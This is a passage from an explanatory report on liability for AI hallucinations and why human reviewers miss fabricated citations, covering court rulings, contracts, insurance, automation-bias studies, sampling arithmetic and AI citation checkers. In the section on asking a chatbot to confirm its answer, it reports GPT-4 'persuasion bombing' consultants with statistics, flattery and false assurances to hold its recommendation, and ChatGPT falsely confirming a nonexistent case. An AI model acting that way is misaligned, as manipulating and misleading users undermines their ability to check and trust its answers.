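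The fullest account is CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), in which lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons summarise the court's notice. The court first held that the chatbot's promise of money did not bind the company. It reasoned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make promises for itself, that the company had not used the chatbot to make such offers, and that Liang could not reasonably have relied on one.

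The court then classified the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so Liang had to show that the company was at fault. If the chatbot were a product, the company could be liable for a defect even if it had been careful. The court reasoned that generated answers have no stable quality that anyone could inspect in advance, and that liability without fault would discourage innovation.

The court considered three duties to decide whether the company was at fault. Providers must strictly control illegal and harmful content, but they do not have to guarantee that every other answer is accurate, since nobody could check answers to unpredictable questions on every subject. They must prominently warn users that the system has limits. They must also use the technical safeguards that are standard in the industry, with stricter requirements for subjects such as health care. The company had met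 these duties, and Liang had suffered no actual harm.

This can be reconciled with *Moffatt*. Air Canada could have checked what its chatbot said about its own refunds, whereas the Chinese company could not have checked every fact about every university. The promise of 100,000 yuan did concern the company's own money, but a bet from a chatbot is much harder to take seriously than an ordinary refund policy. Moffatt had also paid for two flights because of the false answer.

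### Why Google lost in Munich

Google's AI Overviews are generated summaries that appear with its search results. In January 2026, a search for a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam" produced an overview that began "Yes". It accused the publisher of luring customers into subscriptions and of changing its name to avoid being traced. Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam". The first source listed, a law firm's article about a different business, did not mention the publisher.

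LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, granted the publisher and a related company an injunction on 28 May. In Germany, search engines normally have to act only after someone tells them about an obvious violation, because they cannot check the whole web. The court refused to extend this protection to the overview because it contained accusations that none of the linked pages made, so these were Google's own statements. The court said Google could have checked them, at least by comparing the overview with the pages it drew on (a support check).

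Google's lawyers argued that users know they should not trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court replied that people remain liable for a false statement even if readers could have looked up the truth. Newspapers are held responsible for a misleading front page on the same principle, because many people read no further. The overview contained no hint that it might be unreliable. If users had to check every link themselves, the feature would lose much of its value.

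The publisher did not have to prove that Google was at fault, because under the rule the court applied, whoever causes this kind of interference can be ordered to stop it. The judges considered whether Google's duty to check should begin only after a complaint. They did not need to decide, because the publisher had complained in February and Google still had not compared the text with its sources.

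This was a preliminary ruling by a lower court, and Google said it would appeal, as Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported. In a statement added to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google also maintained that its overviews "reflect" information already on the web, although the court had found that this one did not.

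Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, argues that German courts are converging on the view that companies are liable for what their AI systems generate. Besides Munich and Hamm, he cites a Frankfurt court that accepted such liability in principle and a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot. According to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026), the Hamburg case concerned Grok, which had falsely claimed on X that an association received government funding. The courts seem to agree, but the Federal Court of Justice could still disagree with them.

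### Do courts expect zero errors?

In *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, Cai asks whether companies must eliminate hallucinations or only take reasonable steps against them. The answer depends partly on what the claimant wants from the court.

| Case | Did the claimant have to show fault? | Did warnings or links help the company? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada (deployer) | Yes | No | C$812.02 to Moffatt |
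| Aesthetify (deployer) | No | No | Order to stop, plus €260 |
| OpenAI (provider and deployer) | Yes | Yes | Claim dismissed |
| Chinese company (provider and deployer) | Yes | Yes | Claim dismissed |
| Google in Munich (provider and deployer) | No | No | Interim order to stop |

In the three cases about compensation, the claimant had to show fault. The two German courts did not require fault, but they were ordering companies to stop repeating a falsehood. A company's past care matters less for such an order. Aesthetify will owe a fine only if it is to blame for a new breach. None of the five rulings made a company pay damages for an error it had taken reasonable care to prevent.

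An order to stop can still be hard to comply with. Aesthetify could block one word, but Google has to keep a model from repeating an accusation in any of hundreds of possible wordings.

The courts also differed on which readers to consider. The Georgia judge considered one journalist who had seen several warnings, while the German judges considered ordinary members of the public who read an answer and move on.

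### What a disclaimer can do for a consultancy

A consultancy gains little from the warnings that protected OpenAI. OpenAI had warned Riehl not to rely on ChatGPT, and Riehl read its answer directly. With the bus report, the analyst sees the chatbot's warning, but the ministry sees only a finished report under the consultancy's name, so the warning gives it no reason to doubt the Marsh article. The warning also makes it harder for the analyst to explain why nobody looked the article up.

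The consultancy could print its own disclaimer that AI had supplied some of the references and nobody had checked them. This might well protect it from a claim, but few ministries would pay the full fee for such a report. The Munich and Hamm judges similarly observed that an answer nobody should trust would be of little use to the company offering it.

Cybersecurity Law & Strategy's *When AI Gets It Wrong* (2026), an article for executives, predicts that professionals who rely on unverified AI output will fall below the standard expected of them. That seems likely given how courts have treated lawyers' filings, but for consultants it remains a prediction.

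### What contracts can settle in advance

A client that wants zero errors can ask for a warranty in the contract, which is a promise that something is true or that the work will meet a certain standard. English law normally implies a term that a firm will provide its services with reasonable care and skill. If the consultancy promises nothing more, the ministry has to show that a competent firm would have caught the Marsh article. If the consultancy also warrants that every cited source exists and supports the claim it is cited for, one false reference breaches the contract, however carefully the firm worked.

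A liability cap limits how much the client can recover. Suppose the bus report cost £200,000, the contract caps the consultancy's liability at that amount, and the ministry loses £1 million by acting on a false finding. If the cap is valid, the ministry bears £800,000 of the loss even if it proves negligence. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap in a firm's standard terms, but a government department with its own lawyers may struggle to persuade a court that the cap is unreasonable.

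The consultancy will also struggle to recover its £200,000 from the provider. *When AI Gets It Wrong* notes that many AI vendors disclaim accuracy and limit their liability, so businesses often bear the whole cost of an error unless they negotiate better terms. If the provider's terms capped its liability at £5,000 in subscription fees, the consultancy would bear at least £195,000 of the loss, even if the technology were to blame.

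A company that relies on such terms has to produce them. Air Canada told the tribunal that its conditions of carriage protected it but did not supply the relevant part. Rivers rejected the defence for that reason, so *Moffatt* does not show whether a well-drafted exclusion would have worked.

Contracts can also require a firm to disclose its use of AI. If the bus contract has such a term and the analyst secretly used a chatbot, the ministry can prove a breach without showing that the chatbot caused any particular error. This would avoid the long argument over which tool produced Deloitte's false references. Newfoundland and Labrador now asks bidders whether they intend to use AI, but the client learns only about the risk from an accurate declaration and still needs a term specifying who will check the output.

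Deloitte's Australian refund is a poor guide to what a client could win in court. Deloitte paid when the department demanded the money, so no judge had to decide whether the firm had broken the contract or what the department had lost.

### Will insurers pay?

Professional liability insurance covers claims that a firm's negligent work caused someone a loss, so an ordinary policy might cover an invented reference like any other careless mistake. But *When AI Gets It Wrong* describes it as unsettled whether losses from AI fall under professional liability, cyber or crime policies, because courts have rarely tested the relevant terms. In April 2026 it predicted that insurers would "soon" introduce exclusions for losses arising from AI.

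The effect of such an exclusion would depend on its wording. If a policy excluded any claim "arising from the use of AI", the insurer might refuse to cover any part of the bus report because an analyst had used a chatbot to format the bibliography. A narrower exclusion might apply only where the generated text itself caused the loss. If the consultancy told the ministry that the AI was to blame, the insurer could quote that explanation when refusing to pay. Calling the same mistake "human error" might keep the firm covered, which gives firms another reason to prefer that phrase.

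### What no court has decided about professional negligence

If the ministry sued over the bus report, it could easily prove some of what Moffatt had to prove, because the consultancy owed it a duty of care and the Marsh article does not exist. The rest of its case would be untested in court.

A court would have to decide how much checking is reasonable. The Hamm judges asked whether the error was foreseeable and easy to prevent, and by that test a consultancy should look up every source it cites. It is less clear whether the firm must also check that every source supports the claim it is cited for, or may do so for only a sample.

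The consultancy might argue that the ministry should not have relied on the report. That argument would be stronger if the ministry had known about the AI use or had already noticed faults in the draft, as Australian officials did when they listed Deloitte's broken links. A client that spots broken links has some reason to look further, but it hired the firm so that it would not have to do the research itself.

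Loss may be the hardest thing to prove. If the recommendations on bus fares are sound despite the false references, the ministry may have lost only the cost of checking them. It could argue that it paid for a properly researched report and received something worth less, but a court would need a way to value the difference. If the ministry had changed its fares because of the report, it would have to show that it would have acted differently without the false evidence.

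Readers who paid nothing would find it harder to hold KPMG liable. A company that bought AI agents after reading KPMG's case studies had no contract with KPMG for the report, and English judges have long been reluctant to make professionals liable to everyone who might read a published document. In *Caparo v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that auditors owed no duty of care to investors who bought shares in reliance on a company's published accounts. A court might treat KPMG's report differently because it was meant to attract business from its readers.

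Even for lawyers, sanctions don't settle whether the client can recover damages. A judge who fines a lawyer for citing invented authorities is protecting the court and the opposing party. If Affable Avenue sued Steven Feldman over the case it lost by default, it would probably have to show that it could have won, or at least settled for less, with a lawyer who cited real law.

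## Why did reviewers miss the errors?

Most of the organisations in these cases already required a person to check AI output. KPMG told staff in its guidelines to validate content and verify sources, and Deloitte said it had trained its Australian staff to check every output. Sullivan & Cromwell went further, according to a letter quoted in Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. Its lawyers had to complete two training modules before they could use generative AI, and the firm tracked who had finished. The modules included repeated warnings about invented cases. The firm's second review still missed the errors.

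A review requirement can fail because nobody does the review, because the reviewer checks something other than the sources, or because the reviewer considers the false passage and accepts it. Outsiders often cannot tell which happened. Deloitte first wrote that staff had reviewed the output for its Australian report and missed some errors, but then accepted that they had not followed the proper review process.

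### Nobody opened the source

Michael Roberts admitted using an AI summary of a price study without checking it. Peter LoDuca signed the filing in *Mata* without opening any of the cases, and State Farm's lawyer thought the software had verified them. Restrepo and colleagues call a similar belief, that a text generator is a database of verified judgments, a category error.

Reviewers may also have skipped the sources out of a habit that used to be sensible. Before language models, an analyst could hardly cite an article without having come across it somewhere. A complete reference was decent evidence that the article existed, so a reviewer could concentrate on the argument. A model can produce an equally complete reference for an article that doesn't exist. None of the firms has offered this explanation, but it would explain how otherwise careful reviewers missed errors in the footnotes.

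The habit may be an old one among lawyers. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), an article in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, claims that many litigators never read the cases they cite, and instead copy citations from earlier documents or rely on a publisher's summary of the judgment. A lawyer with more than thirty years in practice replied in the comments that this was unfamiliar. Neither the article nor the comment includes data.

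Some people may start checking only after an invented source has fooled them. In a survey reported in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), law students who had come across fabricated citations several times reported an average verification score of 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for students who had come across none. But students who check more citations also find more fabricated ones, so the survey cannot show that bad experiences made them careful.

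### The reviewer checked something else

LoDuca reviewed the filing in *Mata* only for style and grammar. Officials at Deloitte's Australian client checked the draft's footnotes for broken links, but that check could not expose invented books that had no links. Their corrections may also have made the footnotes look more thoroughly checked than they were.

Reading for style is a particularly poor way to find fabricated output. When a tired analyst writes a report, clumsy sentences and inconsistent references might warn a reviewer that the research was careless too. Language models write fluently whether or not the content is true, so the reviewer doesn't get that warning.

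### How readily do people accept wrong AI advice?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed 18 relevant studies in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*. They were interested in tools that an organisation offers as its own, such as customer-service chatbots and workplace assistants, but most of the evidence came from related settings such as web searches, quizzes and simulated advice.

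The review separates skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong), verification (comparing it with another source) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). People can doubt an answer and still use it, or check it and fail to spot the error. The review classifies all 18 studies as examining reliance, but only six as examining verification and two as examining skepticism. Researchers therefore know much more about whether people accept false answers than about whether they try to check them.

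General warnings had the weakest effects. In one randomised trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used the chatbot's diagnostic advice. Another experiment, with 400 participants, tested a disclaimer and two other interventions. Each made people rely less on wrong advice in at least some settings, but people generally did not get better at telling good advice from bad. More specific information seems to work better, as people caught more errors when researchers described where a particular system tended to fail.

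Showing sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, whereas explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. If they are right, an invented reference is especially misleading, because it looks like an aid to checking but only reassures a reader who never looks it up.

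Training does not remove automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, including in how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. For half the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six suggestions.

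The doctors given error-free suggestions averaged 84.9%, and those given some suggestions with errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since only half of the second group's suggestions contained errors, the gap on the cases with errors would be about 28 points if the two groups did equally well on the rest. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the average gap probably understates the effect on those who read the advice.

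Experienced reviewers catch more errors, but they still miss too many. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
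|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The study used no real AI system, and the researchers chose the error rate, so these figures do not predict how often a hospital would make such mistakes. But the first ten suggestions resemble the few references an analyst looks up and finds genuine before he or she stops checking.

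Some groups resist wrong advice better than others. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants made an identification and then saw AI advice that could contradict it. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for cadets at the US Military Academy. The cadets' training may explain the difference, or the academy may attract people who are harder to sway.

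These participants had formed their own opinion before they saw the advice, and the radiologists had the image in front of them. A reviewer who reads "K. Marsh, 2021" has no opinion about whether the article exists and nothing on the page to judge it by. The medical error rates therefore cannot be applied to footnotes. Checking a footnote is also more conclusive than taking a second look at a mammogram, which can leave a doctor unsure, because a search of the journal's archive will normally settle whether Marsh's article exists. For invented sources, automation bias mainly helps explain why nobody ran the search.

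The effort of correcting an error also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work.

### Asking the chatbot to confirm its own answer

A user can also try to check an answer by questioning the chatbot that produced it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study in which researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees, who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. When the employees questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances of transparency, but kept the same conclusion.

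The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants changed their minds because of it, and newer models may respond differently. Still, a reply from the same chatbot adds no independent evidence. In *Mata*, Judge Castel's decision records that Steven Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and ChatGPT wrongly answered that it was.

### Does checking cost more than the AI saves?

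Language models have made drafting much faster, but a person still needs about as long as before to read a judgment or a journal article. In *The Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, defines the net value of an AI tool as the efficiency gain minus the cost of verifying its output. Because lawyers have strict duties of honesty and accuracy, Yuvaraj expects verification costs to rise with the efficiency gains, leaving a net value in legal work that is often negligible.

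Above the Law's *Like Lawyers In Pompeii* illustrates this with an imaginary research task. A lawyer would need ten hours to do it by hand, while an AI tool does it almost immediately and cites 25 cases. Confirming that every case exists and supports its claim might take eight hours, or about 19 minutes per case. The table shows how the time saved changes with the checking time per case, ignoring the few minutes spent using the tool.

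| Minutes per case | Hours to check 25 cases | Hours saved out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.1 | 7.9 |
| 19 | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| 24 | 10.0 | 0 |
| 30 | 12.5 | −2.5 |

The paradox therefore holds in this example only if checking takes about 20 minutes or more per case. It could plausibly take that long to check whether a long judgment supports the claim it is cited for. But five minutes is more than enough to check that a case exists, and at that rate the lawyer would still save almost eight hours. The time verification takes could explain why a firm did not reread every source, but it is a poor explanation for citing books and judgments that do not exist.

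Nobody seems to have measured these times in real legal work. Slaw criticises the paper for lacking such data, and Yuvaraj (2025) calls the idea a hypothesis in *Lawyers should keep their own counsel when it comes to using AI*.

Slaw also objects that verification has always been part of a lawyer's job. This is a good point, because it means the ten hours should include reading the cases. Suppose a lawyer working by hand spends three hours finding cases and seven reading them. A lawyer using AI still has to read them, so the tool can save at most three hours. That saving is small, but the reading is not extra work created by AI.

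Invented cases create extra work, as the lawyer who replied to the article pointed out, because ordinary research doesn't involve searching for judgments that don't exist. A reviewer with a full case reference should be able to check quickly in a legal database whether the case is real. Checking vague references, like many of KPMG's, could take much longer.

Even when AI saves time after proper checking, lawyers are tempted to skip the checks because that saves more. In the example, a lawyer who spends eight hours checking saves two hours instead of the ten saved by checking nothing. A firm might also promise the client the larger saving in advance. If it prices the job at two hours because "AI does the research", the lawyer has roughly enough time to confirm that the 25 cases exist, but not to read them.

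Penalties can make checking worthwhile. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) argues that lawyers still check AI-generated briefs because sanctions have made skipping the check more expensive than doing it. But the continuing stream of court cases shows that some lawyers still skip it. Consultants are probably even less likely to check, because no opposing firm is paid to look for their mistakes.

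### What happens to review when output doubles?

Software companies record who reviewed each piece of work, so they offer better evidence on this question than consultancies do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The measure of output was the number of pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague can review before they go into the product. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

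Output per developer had doubled by April 2026. The company's total output grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
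| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have handled the extra work mainly by approving more of it without comment. This does not prove that they were careless, since good code may need no comment.

Reducing review did not obviously lower quality. The share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to open a new feature. This is evidence that less human review does not always let more errors through. Automated reviewers may have caught some of what people no longer looked for, or the earlier human reviews may have caught little.

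He and colleagues warn that many defects never lead to a reversal. They found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but they could not rule out that quality had suffered. The result also transfers poorly to consultancy reports. Bad code may crash a program or fail a test, which gives someone a reason to reverse it, but a false footnote causes no such failure. The invented studies in Newfoundland and Labrador's health plan were public for almost six months, and a count of withdrawn references over that period would not have revealed them.

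The decline in review seems to have had more to do with workload than with developers' trust in AI. People reviewed a smaller share of all changes, not just those labelled as AI-written. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as those without the label.

Evidence from public software projects is mixed. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on the code-sharing site GitHub received no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, in public AI projects at 224 organisations, the human review rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-written changes than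 for other changes. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few very prolific contributors may account for most of it.

### Which organisational causes do the cases show?

Few organisations have published an internal review, so the evidence comes mainly from court testimony, official inquiries and letters. This evidence supports some popular explanations much better than others.

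| Possible cause | Where the record shows it | Where it is an inference |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody took responsibility for the sources | *Mata*; West Midlands Police | Both Deloitte reports; KPMG |
| The reviewer read for style or argument | *Mata* | Deloitte; EY; KPMG |
| Somebody used AI without telling those who needed to know | Deloitte in Australia; West Midlands Police | KPMG; EY; PwC |
| The writer was in a hurry | Roberts's correction | Deloitte in Australia; Sullivan & Cromwell |
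| The fee left too little time for checking | None | The consultancies |

When several people work on a document, each can assume that somebody else opened the sources. LoDuca trusted Schwartz's research, and Schwartz trusted ChatGPT. At West Midlands Police, some of the material in the report on Maccabi Tel Aviv never went through the intelligence unit that could have validated it.

Something similar may have happened at Deloitte. Near the end of the Australian project, its staff asked AI tools to complete citations. If those staff had not written the passages that needed citations, they may not have known which books the writers meant, and an invented title by a real professor would have looked plausible. The writers may never have seen the completed list. Deloitte has not said who did what, so this is only a guess.

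Undisclosed AI use makes the problem worse, since people who do not know that a chatbot supplied a reference have less reason to doubt it. West Midlands Police staff did not initially tell their chief constable that they had used Copilot. Deloitte's Australian client knew that the firm was using AI to analyse code, but not that staff had also used it on the footnotes. It is unclear whether the partner who approved the report knew.

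Roberts said he had answered his critics too quickly, which is direct evidence of haste. In the other cases there are only hints. Sullivan & Cromwell's errors were in an emergency motion. The Australian officials sent Deloitte their list of footnote faults on 1 July, and the Final Report is dated three days later. That is little time to revise a long report, but enough to look up 141 footnotes.

The case for fee pressure is weaker still. Looking up every footnote in Deloitte's two Australian documents would have cost about A$7,700, as estimated earlier, which is less than 2% of the contract price. Managers may still have left no hours for it in the project plan. Timesheets would show whether they did, but none of the consultancies appears to have released any.

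## Which checks and sign-off rules would have stopped them?

Searching for every work cited in the footnotes of Deloitte's Australian report would have exposed the invented books with little effort. It would not have caught a real study cited for the opposite of what it found, or a case study about a system the customer never used. The table matches each kind of error with a check and an earlier case that the check would probably have caught.

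| Error | Check | Earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Existence check: find a record of the work and compare its details | A catalogue search or an email to Lisa Burton Crawford would have exposed the two books Deloitte made up |
| Real source that does not support the claim | Support check: read the relevant passage | Opening the Berkeley Lab study would have shown Michael Roberts that solar prices had doubled |
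| Wrong figure | Recalculation from the raw data | Rebuilding a monthly advertising report from the client's account would reveal clicks listed under the wrong period |
| False case study | Confirmation by the organisation named | UBS and the NHS told a newspaper that KPMG's accounts of them were wrong, and could have told KPMG |

Checking that a source exists is quick only if the reference gives enough detail to find it. GPTZero notes that consulting firms customarily use short endnotes, which is partly why it could not trace 12 of KPMG's 45 endnotes. A firm could solve this by requiring a web address or other identifier for every source and keeping a copy of each, since web pages change.

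Asking the organisation can catch errors that checking whether a source supports the claim would miss. KPMG's case study of the French railway company SNCF mentioned an app that, according to GPTZero, SNCF had replaced around 2022. KPMG's figures for the medical booking service Doctolib also seem to date from that year. An old press release might support both passages, but somebody at either company would have noticed that they were out of date. However, organisations like to look advanced, so they are more reliable on whether they use a system than on how much it has helped them.

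To recalculate a report's figures, a reviewer needs the workings as well as the finished report. In March 2026, in a case that did not involve AI, two research groups examined a Hawaiʻi state study of the savings from switching to liquefied natural gas. One of them, UHERO, which published Roberts's report three months later, confirmed that key calculations left out the cost of the gas, according to Big Island Now. The error was in a spreadsheet formula, so a reviewer who had only the written study would have struggled to find it. The ministry that commissioned the bus report could ask for the consultancy's spreadsheets and data.

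Some figures, such as the unsourced industry average in the advertising report, come with no raw data. If the agency could not find a source, it should have deleted the number.

### How much does a small sample miss?

A firm that saves time by checking only a few references can miss many false ones. Suppose the bus report has 140 references, 20 of them false, and a reviewer checks ten at random. The chance that the first is genuine is 120/140. If it is, the chance that the second is genuine is 119/139, and so on down to 111/131 for the tenth. Multiplying the ten fractions gives 0.202, so about one time in five the reviewer would find ten genuine sources and approve a report with 20 false ones.

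The table gives the chance that a random sample contains none of the false references.

| False references among 140 | Sample of 10 | Sample of 30 | Sample of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 79% | 50% |
| 2 | 86% | 62% | 25% |
| 5 | 69% | 29% | 3% |
| 20 | 20% | 0.5% | Almost 0 |

Sampling works worst when only a few references are false. The reviewer would have to open 109 of the 140 references to have a 95% chance of finding at least one of two false ones. Opening the other 31, at five minutes each, would take less than three more hours.

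These figures also assume that the reviewer chooses references at random. False references tend to cluster, because writers may use a chatbot for one chapter and not another. A reviewer who looked up only endnotes 38 to 40 in KPMG's report would have checked three citations that GPTZero classed as accurate and missed endnote 41, which it classed as a hallucination.

A sample can still give a useful warning, but finding one invented source should lead the firm to check the whole list. On average, a sample of ten from the bus report would contain one or two of the 20 false references. If the reviewer corrects only those and delivers the report, at least 18 will probably remain.

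Sampling is easier to defend for support checks because they take much longer. Ali and Elawady advise starting with the citations behind the central claims. This makes more sense than choosing at random, because a misread study does more damage if a recommendation depends on it.

### Can software check the references?

Liu and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find citation errors in legal writing. They took 1,000 excerpts from briefs filed in American federal appeals courts between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had ChatGPT, and inserted errors into half of them. They added 300 model-written descriptions of what a case had decided, most of them wrong. The agents could look up citations in CourtListener, a free database of judgments, read the judgments and search the web, and they kept a running list of what they had verified, rejected or not yet settled.

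Liu and colleagues compared five models on 390 of the 1,300 excerpts. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest recall, meaning that it found the largest share of the errors, at 84.4%. Its F1 score was only 55.0%. F1 combines recall (R) with precision (P), which is the share of a model's warnings that point to a real error:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Rearranging this gives the precision:

P = (F1 × R) / (2R − F1) = (0.550 × 0.844) / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.408

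This calculation works here because the researchers' table of results also gives a precision of 40.8%, which means about six in ten of GPT-5's warnings were false alarms. The calculation would not generally work if the researchers had scored each excerpt separately and averaged the results.

The researchers also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, with the newer model Claude Opus 4.8. The table applies the measured rates to 100 real errors.

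| Checker | Errors caught | Errors missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84 | 16 | About 122 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 63 | 37 | About 20 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 65 | 35 | About 160 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67 | 33 | About 329 |

Claude Code had the best F1 score, 68.8%, but a law firm might still prefer GPT-5. Claude Code, which used the newer model, wasted much less of the reviewer's time but missed more than twice as many errors. A false alarm takes a few minutes to check, while a missed error can lead to a fine or a lost case. The two agents also used different software around the model, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference came from the model itself. AI companies have since released stronger models, which may waste less time and miss fewer errors.

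False alarms would be a bigger nuisance in most real documents. About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset contained an error, far more than in a competent report. If two of the bus report's 140 references were false and each checker flagged genuine ones as often as it did in the test, GPT-5 would raise about 55 false alarms and Claude Code about nine. These are rough estimates, since one citation can trigger several warnings. At five minutes each, GPT-5's warnings would take just under five hours to investigate, compared with almost 12 hours to look up all 140 references by hand.

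GPT-5 caught every non-existent citation in the test and every case name attached to the wrong reference number. The result for non-existent citations is less impressive because Liu and colleagues invented the series of law reports they cited, whereas a chatbot is more likely to invent a case in a real series. GPT-5 also found 83.2% of the misrepresented holdings, which only a support check can catch, and missed about one in six.

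A genuine citation can look fabricated if a database doesn't include it. The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 87 of them, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code 14. GPT-5 avoided some false alarms by looking elsewhere, for example by finding another court document that cited the same case. Better models cannot fully solve this problem, because the page numbers for many judgments are available only through paid services. Checking a consultancy's references may be harder still, since no single database covers press releases, company web pages and government factsheets.

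GPT-5 needed an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, although half the excerpts had no more than two citations. It reached the limit of 30 steps on 29.5% of excerpts, often after repeating searches that had already failed. Among the missed errors that Liu and colleagues examined, GPT-5 had run out of steps in 36.7% of cases. In another 30.6%, it had made mistakes such as stopping early or returning its answer in the wrong format. The longest brief they collected had over 1,000 citations, so these problems could be worse in full documents.

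A firm that uses such a checker would therefore be safer accepting a reference only when the software or a person has found the source and saved a copy, and having a person investigate all the others. It should not accept a reference just because the software raised no warning, since the software may never have reached it.

### What should a sign-off record?

Peter LoDuca signed the filing in *Mata* under penalty of perjury, and EY put three people's names on its loyalty-fraud report. Neither prevented the errors. Sign-off would have been a better check if the person signing had needed to see evidence that somebody had opened the sources.

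For the bus report, that evidence could be a list with an entry for every reference and important figure. The entries below are made-up examples, and each would also include the checker's name and the date.

| Item | What the checker found | Evidence saved | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsh (2021), on fares and job search | No such article in the journal's contents for 2021 or in a library catalogue | The contents page | Delete the reference and the claim |
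| Hughes (2019), on unemployment | The article exists but measures only ticket prices | The article, with the relevant page marked | Rewrite the claim |
| "38 of its 112 routes" | The county withdrew no routes | The county's list of routes | Delete the sentence |

The checker deletes both the reference and the Marsh claim, because nothing else supports the claim. If the consultancy instead looked for a real article that seemed to fit, it would face the same objection that Christopher Rudge made to Deloitte's replacement references. The consultancy should restore the claim only if somebody finds evidence for it.

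Saved copies of the cited sources make it harder to sign off on a check without doing it, but the copies have to come from a publisher, library or database. A chatbot can invent a source's text too, as ChatGPT did with the excerpts that LoDuca gave the court.

One person should be responsible for the list even if several people fill it in, so that nobody can assume a colleague opened the sources. That person should be someone who did not write the report, and has to check the version the client will receive. If anyone adds or reformats a reference afterwards, that entry becomes blank again. Under this rule, Deloitte could not have treated its late use of chatbots on the footnotes as mere "publishing related tasks".

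The project plan also needs to include time for these checks. Checking that all 140 references exist would take almost 12 hours, at five minutes each. Checking that every reference supports the report's claims would take about 47 hours, or six working days, at 20 minutes each. If the recommendations depend on 40 of the references, checking only those for support would take about 13 hours. A consultancy could therefore confirm that every source exists and that the most important ones support the report's claims in about 25 hours.

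Finally, the owner needs the power to stop delivery. This is hard to arrange in a firm that will lose money or annoy a client by being late. The client can help by agreeing in the contract to a short extension, without penalty, if the final check finds a false source, which gives the consultancy less reason to deliver the work anyway and hope nobody notices.

These rules would have caught LoDuca's failure, because he would have had no saved judgments to show. They might also have helped Sullivan & Cromwell, which has described its policies and training but hasn't said which documents its second reviewer opened.

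### Signing for what an AI agent does

AI agents can send emails, publish pages and file documents themselves, so a firm may have no obvious point at which a person approves the finished work. Some software companies propose systems that would prevent an agent from taking an important step until a named person had authorised it with a digital signature. The software calculates a short code from the exact file or instruction, and the person signs that code with a secret key. Anyone can later check whose key was used and whether the file or instruction has changed.

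A digital signature could reveal whether a referencing tool had altered a report after its review. In KPMG's case, GPTZero's investigators could only guess whether this had happened. But a digital signature does not prove that the signer opened any sources, just as LoDuca's signature did not.

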